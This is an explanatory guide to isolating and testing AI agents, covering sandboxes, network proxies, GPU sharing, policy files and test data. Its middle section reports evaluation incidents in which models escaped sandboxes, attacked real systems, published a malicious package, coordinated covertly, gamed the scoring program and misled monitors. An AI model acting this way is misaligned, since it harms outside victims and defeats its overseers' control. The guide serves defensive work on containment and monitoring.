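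Operators can hide most of the start-up time by keeping a few virtual machines running idle, or by saving a snapshot of one that has already started and restoring it when needed. The agent's software may take longer to load than the sandbox, so a useful snapshot includes the packages and data the agent will need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of small snapshots, each suited to some of the programs that agents write. Start-up was 3 to 22 times faster than with existing methods that used the same storage.

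### Shared GPUs and their drivers

The downloaded model probably needs a graphics processor (GPU), and giving it access to one weakens the boundary. A program controls a GPU through the manufacturer's driver, much of which runs inside the host's kernel. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that gVisor forwards a program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, but only for certain driver versions. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor therefore doesn't protect against every flaw in the driver, though it still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel. Other GPU software can also weaken the boundary. The security company Wiz found that a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, let a program escape from its container. The first fix was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 closed the remaining gap.

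Sharing one GPU between several programs adds another risk. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) compares two NVIDIA methods for sharing. MPS lets programs run side by side and keeps the GPU busy, but a fault in one program can bring down the others. MIG divides the GPU into separate hardware partitions, which contain faults but often leave capacity unused. The paper does not cover whether one program can spy on another. For security, Google Cloud advises against letting sandboxed programs take turns on a GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from one another.

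The strictest arrangement gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes how to do this in Docker's sandboxes. The host gives up its driver for that GPU, and the sandboxed program controls the hardware directly. Docker still calls the feature experimental, and it requires a GPU that nothing else is using. *C8s* (2026) finds the same limit in confidential computing, where the hardware protects a virtual machine's data even from the host. Each such machine needs its own GPU or its own partition. For a small firm, the cost of an extra GPU may matter far more than the start-up times above.

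### Settings inside the boundary

Even a strong sandbox is of little use if the operator gives the program inside it every file and an open network connection. The NVIDIA guidance comes from the company's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking systems. It treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writing to any file outside the workspace, the folder in which the agent does its task.
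- Block all changes to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the workspace.

Configuration files need special protection because they can contain commands that other software runs later, often outside the sandbox. An agent that changes one could therefore affect future sessions or other users. NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from changing these files even with a user's approval, so a person has to make any edits by hand. Its guidance is for coding agents on developers' computers, but the support firm has equivalents, such as the model's standing instructions, its list of tools and the plugin's settings.

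For everything else in the file system, Anthropic's guide gives a sample container configuration in which system files are read-only and the program can write only to temporary folders that disappear when the container stops. If the firm wants to keep some of the output, the agent can write to a separate layer on top of the original files, and staff can inspect that layer before accepting the changes. A program can still leak data from read-only folders, which often contain passwords and keys left in settings files. The firm should copy in only the files that the task needs.

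Anthropic's sample also limits the container to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes, which protects the other programs on the machine. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested a group of agents that shared 8 GB of memory. When the researchers removed the kernel's control over memory growth, the work took 44.3% longer and the system ran out of memory three times. A hostile agent could do more damage than these busy ones. Sandlock enforces its own limits by counting a program's requests. Wang and Zheng consider that enough for buggy programs but recommend the kernel's built-in limits against hostile ones.

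A sandbox also becomes more dangerous over time, as it collects passwords, customer data and leftover programs. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it regularly, for example every week. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends one sandbox per session, because a shared sandbox can carry data or instructions from one user to the next. The support firm should discard the sandbox after each ticket, or one customer's details could appear in a reply to another.

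When an agent needs something the rules do not allow, NVIDIA accepts case-by-case approval by a person, except for actions on a central forbidden list, which no approval can override. It wants a new approval every time, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. People begin to approve frequent requests without reading them, so the firm should allow routine actions in advance and keep approvals for rare cases.

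### Blocking the network and hiding the credentials

A sandboxed program should start with no outside connections. The operator then adds the few destinations the task requires to an allowlist. The block must include the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, because a lookup can carry data out in the name itself. According to *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot because its network filter did not cover that route.

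Some tasks need both a connection and a credential. If the agent holds the credential, anyone who takes control of the agent can copy it and use it elsewhere. Anthropic and NVIDIA recommend keeping credentials outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's version, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) adds the credential to each permitted request on its way out.

Ghosh describes such a proxy in detail. Each agent runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, so it can communicate only through a few channels that the host provides. Suppose that the scheduling plugin runs there and asks its vendor's booking service for free appointments:

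1. The plugin sends its request to a forwarding program inside the microVM. Where the access key should be, the request contains a meaningless placeholder.
2. The forwarder passes the request to the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy finds the booking service on the allowlist and looks up its address. It always refuses certain addresses, including those on internal networks and the one from which a cloud server reads information about itself.
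4. A separate program called the signer, which nothing in the microVM can reach, permits the connection and signs a record of the decision.
5. The proxy connects to the exact address it has checked and makes sure that the encrypted connection names the same service.
6. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, in the one field where the key belongs, and sends the request.
7. When the answer arrives, the proxy removes the key if it appears there and returns the rest to the plugin.

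In the normal setting, a request to a service not on the allowlist waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. If the signer is not running, no traffic leaves the environment.

Ghosh's first version passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, and Ghosh fixed nine flaws that automated tests with malformed input uncovered. Nobody else seems to have published a test of it, and it does not yet use the extra restrictions that Firecracker offers for its monitor. In this design, the proxy controls which services the plugin can contact but does not check what the plugin sends them. A hostile plugin could therefore make any request that the booking service accepts from the key, even though it could not steal the key itself.

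The proxy refuses internal addresses, so it would also block a lookup in a customer database on the firm's own network. For such lookups, the firm could use another method Anthropic describes and write a small tool that runs outside the sandbox. The tool accepts a narrow request such as "fetch this account", carries it out with its own credential, and returns only the result to the agent.

Anthropic's free tool, sandbox-runtime, uses a proxy that checks less than Ghosh's. By default, it trusts the destination name that the program supplies and does not look inside encrypted traffic, so a program could give a permitted name and reach a different service. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but the operator has to install a certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy. Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, but those attempts fail if the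 sandbox has no other route out.

### What current coding agents enforce

Among ordinary products, these controls are most widely documented for coding agents. The agent's own software applies some of them by checking an action before it starts, while the operating system applies others by checking every request as the program runs. Anthropic's guide covers both kinds for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and for sandbox-runtime.

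| Control | Where the check happens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: rules that allow a tool call, block it or ask the user | Application |
| Claude Code: approval before deleting important folders | Application |
| Claude Code: summaries in place of raw web search results | Application |
| Claude Code's sandbox mode: limits on files and network for shell commands | Operating system |
| sandbox-runtime: list of permitted internet domains | Proxy, while the operating system blocks other routes |

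Application checks are easy to understand and can take account of the task, but NVIDIA considers them insufficient on their own. Once an approved command starts another program, the application can no longer monitor or control what that program does. The operating system's limits apply to every program in the sandbox, however it started. Pirch and colleagues found the weaker approach, relying on application checks, even in NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product that wraps an existing agent in a more secure runtime.

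A sandbox may also cover only part of a product. NVIDIA notes that many agents apply it only to shell commands, while plugins, their start-up scripts and file-editing tools run outside it. A buyer should ask which parts run inside the sandbox.

The same product can be isolated differently depending on where it runs. Prasakis (2026) reports in *SideKernel* that the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build all rely on restrictions by the operating system or a language runtime, so none of them gives the agent a separate kernel. Companies that host agents for many customers usually choose stronger isolation. *Tide* (2026) lists Codex and Claude Code among the hosted services that run each agent in its own microVM.

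Many developers use no sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in one. Most respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, so the figure is only a rough indication. Still, the support firm should not assume that a developer who tried the model on a laptop did so safely.

### A boundary for the support firm

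The firm needs to isolate the plugin, the runtime that carries out the model's requests, and the software that runs the model.

The plugin is third-party code, so it and the runtime should run in separate microVMs for each ticket. If they shared one, hostile code in the plugin could alter the program that is supposed to check its requests. Using Moore and Zenla's figure of 2.4 seconds per start, two microVMs for each of 2,000 daily tickets would take a total of 160 minutes of start-up time a day across the firm's machines. Customers would notice little of this if the firm kept a few microVMs ready, so speed is a poor reason to use a plain container instead.

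The model needs a GPU, and microVM support for GPUs is still immature, so the firm could instead run the model under gVisor on a separate machine, with a GPU that nothing else uses. A flaw in the GPU driver might then expose that machine, including the tickets passing through it, but not the plugin's credentials or the customer database. The model only receives and returns text, so its machine needs a connection to the runtime but no internet access. The gVisor project (2026) has demonstrated a similar separation, with three agents and their model server in different sandboxes, though it says the example has no practical purpose.

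The plugin's proxy should allow connections only to the booking service, and during isolated testing it should connect only to a mock version of that service. Account lookups should go through the firm's own narrow tool, which can return made-up customer records until the firm is ready to use real ones.

If the firm's cloud provider does not support microVMs, gVisor is a reasonable substitute for isolating the plugin and the runtime, provided the firm first runs the same tests with and without it, as Tencent did. A carefully configured container might be enough if the firm dropped the outside plugin and wrote all the tools itself, and the agent could not run its own commands.

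## Checking that the test environment is really closed

The support firm's engineers configured the sandbox so that the plugin can reach only a mock booking service and the model's machine has no route to the internet. Somebody still has to try the forbidden connections from inside the sandbox and confirm that they fail. The software may not have applied the settings, a colleague may since have changed a connected system, or a permitted connection may give access to more systems than anyone realised.

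In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had attacked real systems during tests. All three had been running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. The model usually has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a practice target. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. A model that answers support tickets has a much tamer job, but several of the mistakes behind these incidents were ordinary ones that the support firm could also make.

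### An open connection that nobody had checked

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents across six runs, all in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds evaluations. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

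In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get further into a security company's systems. In the last exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real.

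Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed any of this at the time, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact when it published its account.

The first count was also too low. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the AI agent it had used for the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

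Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An organisation checking its own old logs could likewise use a simple program to search for such signs before having a model judge what happened.

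### A closed connection with a flaw behind it

OpenAI's test environment was better sealed. According to OpenAI's first statement and later updates (2026), its ExploitGym evaluation gave models no direct internet access. They could install software packages only through Artifactory, a service that ran inside OpenAI's network and fetched packages from outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

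*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tested this sandbox and considered it sound. The weak point was a supporting service that needed internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed other sandbox escapes by the same unreleased model earlier that week.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

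- On 12 May, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access at around that time, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered.
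- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw.
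- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw and set up a new message board.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

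When OpenAI resumed work, it believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had blocked the flaw the agents had used, but they could still reach a service with its own internet connection, so a single new flaw was enough to get them out again.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. There was so much text that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which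 they describe as often unreliable.

Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions, but METR concludes that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the right flag but suspected that the program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

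Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without any warning from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July when nobody yet knew who was responsible, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company found no tampering with public models or data sets. It closed the two flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The detection was not especially fast. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

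OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, required a microVM for every workload there, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. In the longer term, it is adding two independent layers of network control for risky workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so that an agent would have to defeat both.

### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's agents did not need to break out of the test environment because they already had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that the institute gave them this access so that they could download tools and work in the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. AISI ran one evaluation 122 times, with seven models and two practice networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two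 of these actions in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. Mythos 5's rate of 21% is high, but it comes from one evaluation under unusually permissive conditions.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. One agent also left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. But AISI admits that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that alert people stopped them rather than a more reliable technical barrier.

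The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. They could have acted sooner if anything had been monitoring the evaluation itself.

AISI identifies several causes. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs without that error. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

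AISI reported in July that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Attacking a system other than the intended target was one of the most common ways to cheat.

### Which faults a simple test would find

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
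| Route to the internet | Left open by mistake | Flaw in a permitted service | Opened on purpose |
| Known scale | 7 runs, 4 incidents | About 700 agents in the attack | 10 of 122 runs |
| What exposed it | Search of old transcripts | Alert about credentials | Alert about outgoing traffic |
| Would a basic connection test have found it? | Yes | Probably not | No, the access was intended |

Trying to open a public website from inside Irregular's environment would have revealed the fault in seconds. The same test would probably have wrongly reassured OpenAI. OpenAI reports that one agent tried to reach the internet on 9 July, and that after the network controls blocked it, the agent got out through Artifactory. To find that route in advance, staff would have had to check every service the sandbox could reach and what each of those services could reach in turn. At AISI the network worked as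 designed, and only a review of the decision to allow internet access could have helped.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic at first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this view, the models attacked real systems because Anthropic had wrongly told them that everything within reach was simulated. The explanation relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

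By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the models as well as its own security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Its later assessment describes biased reasoning, in which the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, in which they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

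Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an outright statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

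The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The research model had stopped on its own, which Anthropic first described as a hopeful sign, but it carried on in most replays.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, other AI models graded many of the results, and METR had not finished its investigation when Anthropic published them. The second account still deserves more weight than the first, because it is less flattering to Anthropic's products and rests on experiments as well as on what the models wrote. It does not excuse the open connection, since Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

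The support firm cannot count on a model, even a newer one, to notice a gap in the test environment and stay inside. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### A checklist for each evaluation

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and it follows them itself. Together with the changes at OpenAI and AISI, they give the following order of work:

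1. Decide whether the test needs the internet, and leave it closed unless someone can justify opening it.
2. Verify the seal from inside the sandbox before the evaluation begins.
3. Confirm that each task can be solved by permitted means.
4. Write the limits into the prompt as instructions.
5. Watch the runs live, and give the people watching the power to stop them.

Anthropic wants testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, because a check at installation can't detect later changes. OpenAI plans to test continuously for the same reason, since gaps often appear through human error or several small changes that look unrelated. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. Testers should instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. They should supervise the attempt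 closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox.

The support firm can begin with a simpler test, in which an engineer tries to reach a harmless public website, the real booking service and the live customer database from inside the plugin's sandbox. All three attempts should fail, while a request to the mock booking service should succeed. If that request also fails, the network may be down, so the other failures don't prove that the rules work. The engineer should repeat the test from the runtime and from the model's machine, because each has its own network rules. The firm should also list every service that these machines are allowed to contact and what each service can reach. Its proxy and account-lookup tool, like OpenAI's Artifactory, accept requests from inside the sandbox and have access that the sandbox lacks.

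Closing the network can make a task impossible, so the tasks need checking afterwards. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents behind web links that it could not open. Nobody had meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get out through Artifactory. The support firm's test tickets could have the same problem, such as a link to a customer's photograph of a broken appliance, or a request for an appointment when the mock calendar is full. The firm can repair those tickets, or keep them and count handing the case to a person as the right answer. OpenAI is changing its training in a similar way, to reward models that recognise a broken task and then ask for help or stop.

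A false statement about the environment can lead a model to mistake real systems for part of the test. "You do not have internet access" becomes false if the isolation fails, so Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet", which still applies as an instruction. The prompt should also name the permitted targets and actions.

However, instructions are a weak barrier. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A limit stated only at the start of a run lasting many hours may have even less effect.

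Live monitoring is meant to catch what the other checks miss. Anthropic has built a classifier, a model that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. In July, it was using such monitoring elsewhere, but not on these evaluations.

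A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Records of actions can be unreliable too. METR found that agents disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors read. Even so, the support firm should keep a separate record of network traffic outside the sandbox, since traffic exposed the agents at AISI.

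The person watching needs the authority to stop a run. On 27 June, the tool worked and staff investigated the alert, but the evaluation continued. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A small firm running invented tickets can stop at once, since a needless pause does little harm.

### Policy files that never take effect

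Some limits are set in a policy file that the agent's own software reads, and these can fail without any visible sign. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, uses such a file. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), the file lets a company control which plugins its developers may use and whether they can skip approval prompts. It overrides developers' own settings. Copilot fetches the file when a developer signs in and refreshes it every hour, so a correction may take up to an hour to reach someone who is already working.

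On 25 September 2026, GitHub added a validator that checks these policy files. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by Convective, a consultancy that sells services in this area, quotes GitHub's reason: formatting errors and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". An administrator who made a typing mistake when banning unapproved plugins could therefore believe the ban was in force when it was not.

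A validator can find mistakes in the file, but even a correct file may have no effect if the agent never loads it or runs somewhere the policy does not cover. When GitHub introduced the file on 1 July, only two versions of Copilot enforced it. GitHub added the desktop app and the cloud agent on 27 July, and GitHub (2026) warned that someone could install an unvetted plugin through any version the policy does not cover.

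Convective recommends starting a new session after each policy change and checking which rules the agent has actually loaded. The next step is to have the agent try to open a forbidden folder, contact a blocked site and use a credential it should not have. A script can repeat these attempts after every change, including updates to the agent's software.

Buyers should also find out what a tool does when it cannot apply a rule. Some tools keep running without a sandbox. The local sandbox that GitHub added to the Copilot app in September stops with an error, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. This sandbox does not cover cloud sessions or remote machines, so a developer who moves a task from a laptop to the cloud needs to test the limits again.

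## Preparing test data that resembles production data

With the test environment sealed, the support firm's model needs tickets to answer, customer accounts to look up and a calendar to book from. These records have to resemble production data closely enough for the test results to be meaningful, but the firm doesn't want to give real customers' details to software it doesn't trust. It has five main options, which it can combine, for example by masking a partial sample.

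| Kind of data | Likeness to production | What can leak | Keeping it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented records | Covers only what the writers think of | Nothing, unless they borrow from real cases | Staff write new records when products or policies change |
| Synthetic data, which a program generates from patterns in real records | Good for common patterns, uneven for rare cases | Near-copies of real records | Retrain the program and check its output again |
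| Masked copy, with identifying details replaced | High, if the masking is consistent | Whatever the masking missed, especially in free text | Copy and mask again |
| Partial sample of real records | High for the records it includes | Everything about the people in the sample | Draw a new sample |
| Full copy | Highest on the day of copying | Everything | The most storage and the longest wait |

### Synthetic data

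To make synthetic data, a firm trains a program called a generator on its real records. The generator then produces new records with similar patterns, but some of these records may be nearly identical to real ones. *TabGift* (2026) compared several generators and found that those whose output matched real data most closely tended to protect privacy less.

Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi (2026) tested three synthetic data generators in *Beyond Marginals*, using two databases of linked tables, which is how firms usually store customer records. One held about 534,000 rows of Formula 1 results, and the other held about 26,300 rows of records from an invented online shop. The privacy score depended mainly on how far the synthetic records were from the nearest real ones. The generators scored 78 to 82% on the racing data but 47 to 53% on the shop data, where all three failed. They attribute the low scores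 to the shop's small tables, some with 120 to 150 rows, which a generator can almost memorise. A small firm may therefore get less privacy from synthetic data than a large one.

The same study measured usefulness by training a prediction program on synthetic records and testing it on real ones, with scores from 27 to 80%. Preserving links between tables matters more to the support firm, which isn't training a predictor, and those scores were higher, at 74 to 98%. All three generators ran with default settings, so tuning might improve the results.

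Synthetic data is particularly weak at reproducing rare cases. In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested generators on six data sets, most of them financial, with 1,000 to 150,000 records each. In the largest, 6.7% of borrowers had been in financial distress. That share was 1.9% in one generator's output, 33% in another's, and 6.3% in the output of the generator that copied the data's patterns best. Across the six data sets, a prediction program was 1 to 13 percentage points less accurate when it used that last generator's output instead of real records.

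Zuo and colleagues also built two generators with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that no single person's record can affect the output much. One produced almost no rare cases for five of the six data sets, and predictions based on its output were usually no better than chance. The other lost accuracy more gradually as the noise increased.

Zuo and colleagues tested for leaks by putting one altered record into the training data of some generators but not others, then trying to tell from the output which generators had been trained on it. They were right 41 to 55% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. They warn that this does not prove the data safe. In most cases their detection program gave the same answer every time, so it may have been too weak to find a leak.

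### Masked copies

Salesforce, whose software many firms use for customer records, sells a tool that masks data in test copies. It can replace a field's contents with random characters, a plausible value from a library or a value that follows a pattern, or it can delete them. According to Salesforce's *Sandboxes* (2025), the tool skips records with an empty required field and some that conflict with the firm's rules against duplicates. It doesn't mask fields that users fill from a fixed menu, such as state or country. If the person running it lacks permission to change a type of record, it leaves all records of that type unmasked. Salesforce advises customers to query the copy afterwards to confirm that the masking worked.

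Masking also has to be consistent. If masking renames one customer Ann Price in the account record and Jo Lund in the ticket, the model may sensibly refuse to discuss the account, and the test will count that as a failure.

Free text is harder to mask than structured fields. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match people across two collections of writing that did not give their real names. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. The study used online profiles and conversations, which probably reveal more than most support tickets. Still, a ticket about a flooded bakery in a small town could identify the bakery's owner without naming them. Salesforce suggests deleting long text that testers don't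 need, but the support firm's model has to read the tickets.

### Partial and full copies

A staging environment, which is a copy of the production set-up for testing before release, can match production software without containing production data. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) advises agencies to make staging mirror production in configurations, libraries and dependencies, and to measure the system there against criteria set in advance. Its advice on staging does not include using production data. In a separate control, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) forbids using the contents of production databases in testing or staging unless that environment is at least as secure as production. The US tax authority, the IRS, is stricter with the agencies that hold its data. They need specific authorisation to test with live tax records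 and should use dummy data wherever possible.

Salesforce sells four tiers of what it calls sandboxes, which are separate copies of a customer's system used for testing. *Sandbox Pricing* lists most prices as a share of what the customer spends on other Salesforce products.

| Tier | What it copies | Data storage | Shortest time between refreshes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Configuration only | 200 MB | 1 day | Included |
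| Developer Pro | Configuration only | 1 GB | 1 day | 5% of spending |
| Partial Copy | Configuration and a sample of records | 5 GB | 5 days | 20% |
| Full | Everything | Same as production | 29 days | 30% |

The two cheaper tiers start without customer records, so they suit invented or synthetic data. For a partial copy, the support firm chooses which types of record to include, and Salesforce adds any others that those types require. Choosing tickets might bring in the matching accounts but leave out the order histories, so the firm should check what was copied. A full copy would quickly go out of date, because the firm would receive 58,000 new tickets in 29 days.

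*The AI Development Guide to Choosing the Right Sandbox* recommends a full-copy sandbox, Salesforce's most expensive tier, for testing how AI handles volume and complexity. It also warns that a full copy includes all the sensitive data, and suggests masking that data. Giving an untrusted model or plugin an unmasked full copy would defeat much of the purpose of isolated testing.

### What "disconnected" requires

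A separate test copy can still affect people outside the test environment. SAP's *Post Refresh Issue*, a support notice for its personnel software, describes a test copy that emailed invitations to real job candidates after a refresh. The refresh had copied their addresses unmasked because nobody had completed the masking section of the request form.

Salesforce describes its test copies as "completely isolated" from production, but a company using one could still email its real contacts by mistake. Each refresh adds ".invalid" to staff email addresses so that messages to them fail, but leaves the addresses in contact records unchanged. By default, a new copy sends only automatic system emails, such as password resets, though an administrator can usually change that setting.

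To disconnect its test data, the support firm has to remove several kinds of connection:

- Live credentials must not be in the copy. SAP leaves out some settings for outside services for security reasons, so staff have to configure them again after each refresh and could easily paste in the live keys.
- Callback addresses must point to simulated services. A callback address is where one system notifies another of an event, and a test order that notifies the real warehouse could send out a real parcel.
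- Emails and text messages must not reach outsiders. Paddle's *Sandbox emails are only sent to your registered email domain* (2024) describes one safeguard, in which the payment company delivers test emails only to the account holder's own domain. Invented companies need reserved addresses such as example.com, since a fictional target in Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real company's domain.
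- The copy must not share storage with production. A test ticket may contain a link to a customer's photograph in the live file store, where a model could delete it. For databases, the Australian control in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1273* requires separate servers for testing and production.
- No change in the test system may reach a live record. Salesforce's copies keep the original record numbers, so a request that went to production by mistake would find the real customer. With new numbers, it would probably find nobody.

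### Simulated services

When the model is cut off from the real services, each one has to be replaced by a simulated service, or mock, that accepts the same requests and returns made-up answers. The simplest mock always gives the same answers, but a better one keeps track of changes, so that an appointment slot is no longer available once the model has booked it.

Some developers have a language model make up the answers instead of programming each service. But *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) warns that such simulators invent facts, lose track of earlier changes and accept requests they should reject. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulator caught every request in the wrong format but only 63 to 71% of those with errors of meaning, depending on the language model it used. For the support firm, such an error might be booking a repair visit for a past date.

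Test systems often grant broader permissions than production systems. Salesforce notes that many testing tasks require permission to modify all data, and that developers may need more access in the test copy than they have in production. An agent tested with that access could fail when the firm takes it away. Worse, the firm might grant the same access in production because the agent worked well with it in testing.

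A mock usually responds immediately, while a real service slows down when it is busy. An addendum to the Digital Transformation Agency's standard for agents requires agencies to evaluate each tool's delays, consistency and ability to recover from faults. The firm could record the real booking service's response times and build similar delays into the mock.

Simulated tools can also return different error messages from real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared the two using 50 recorded exchanges with the workplace app Lark, half of which had failed. A simple simulator returned generic errors instead of Lark's own error codes, which an agent might need to decide whether to try again.

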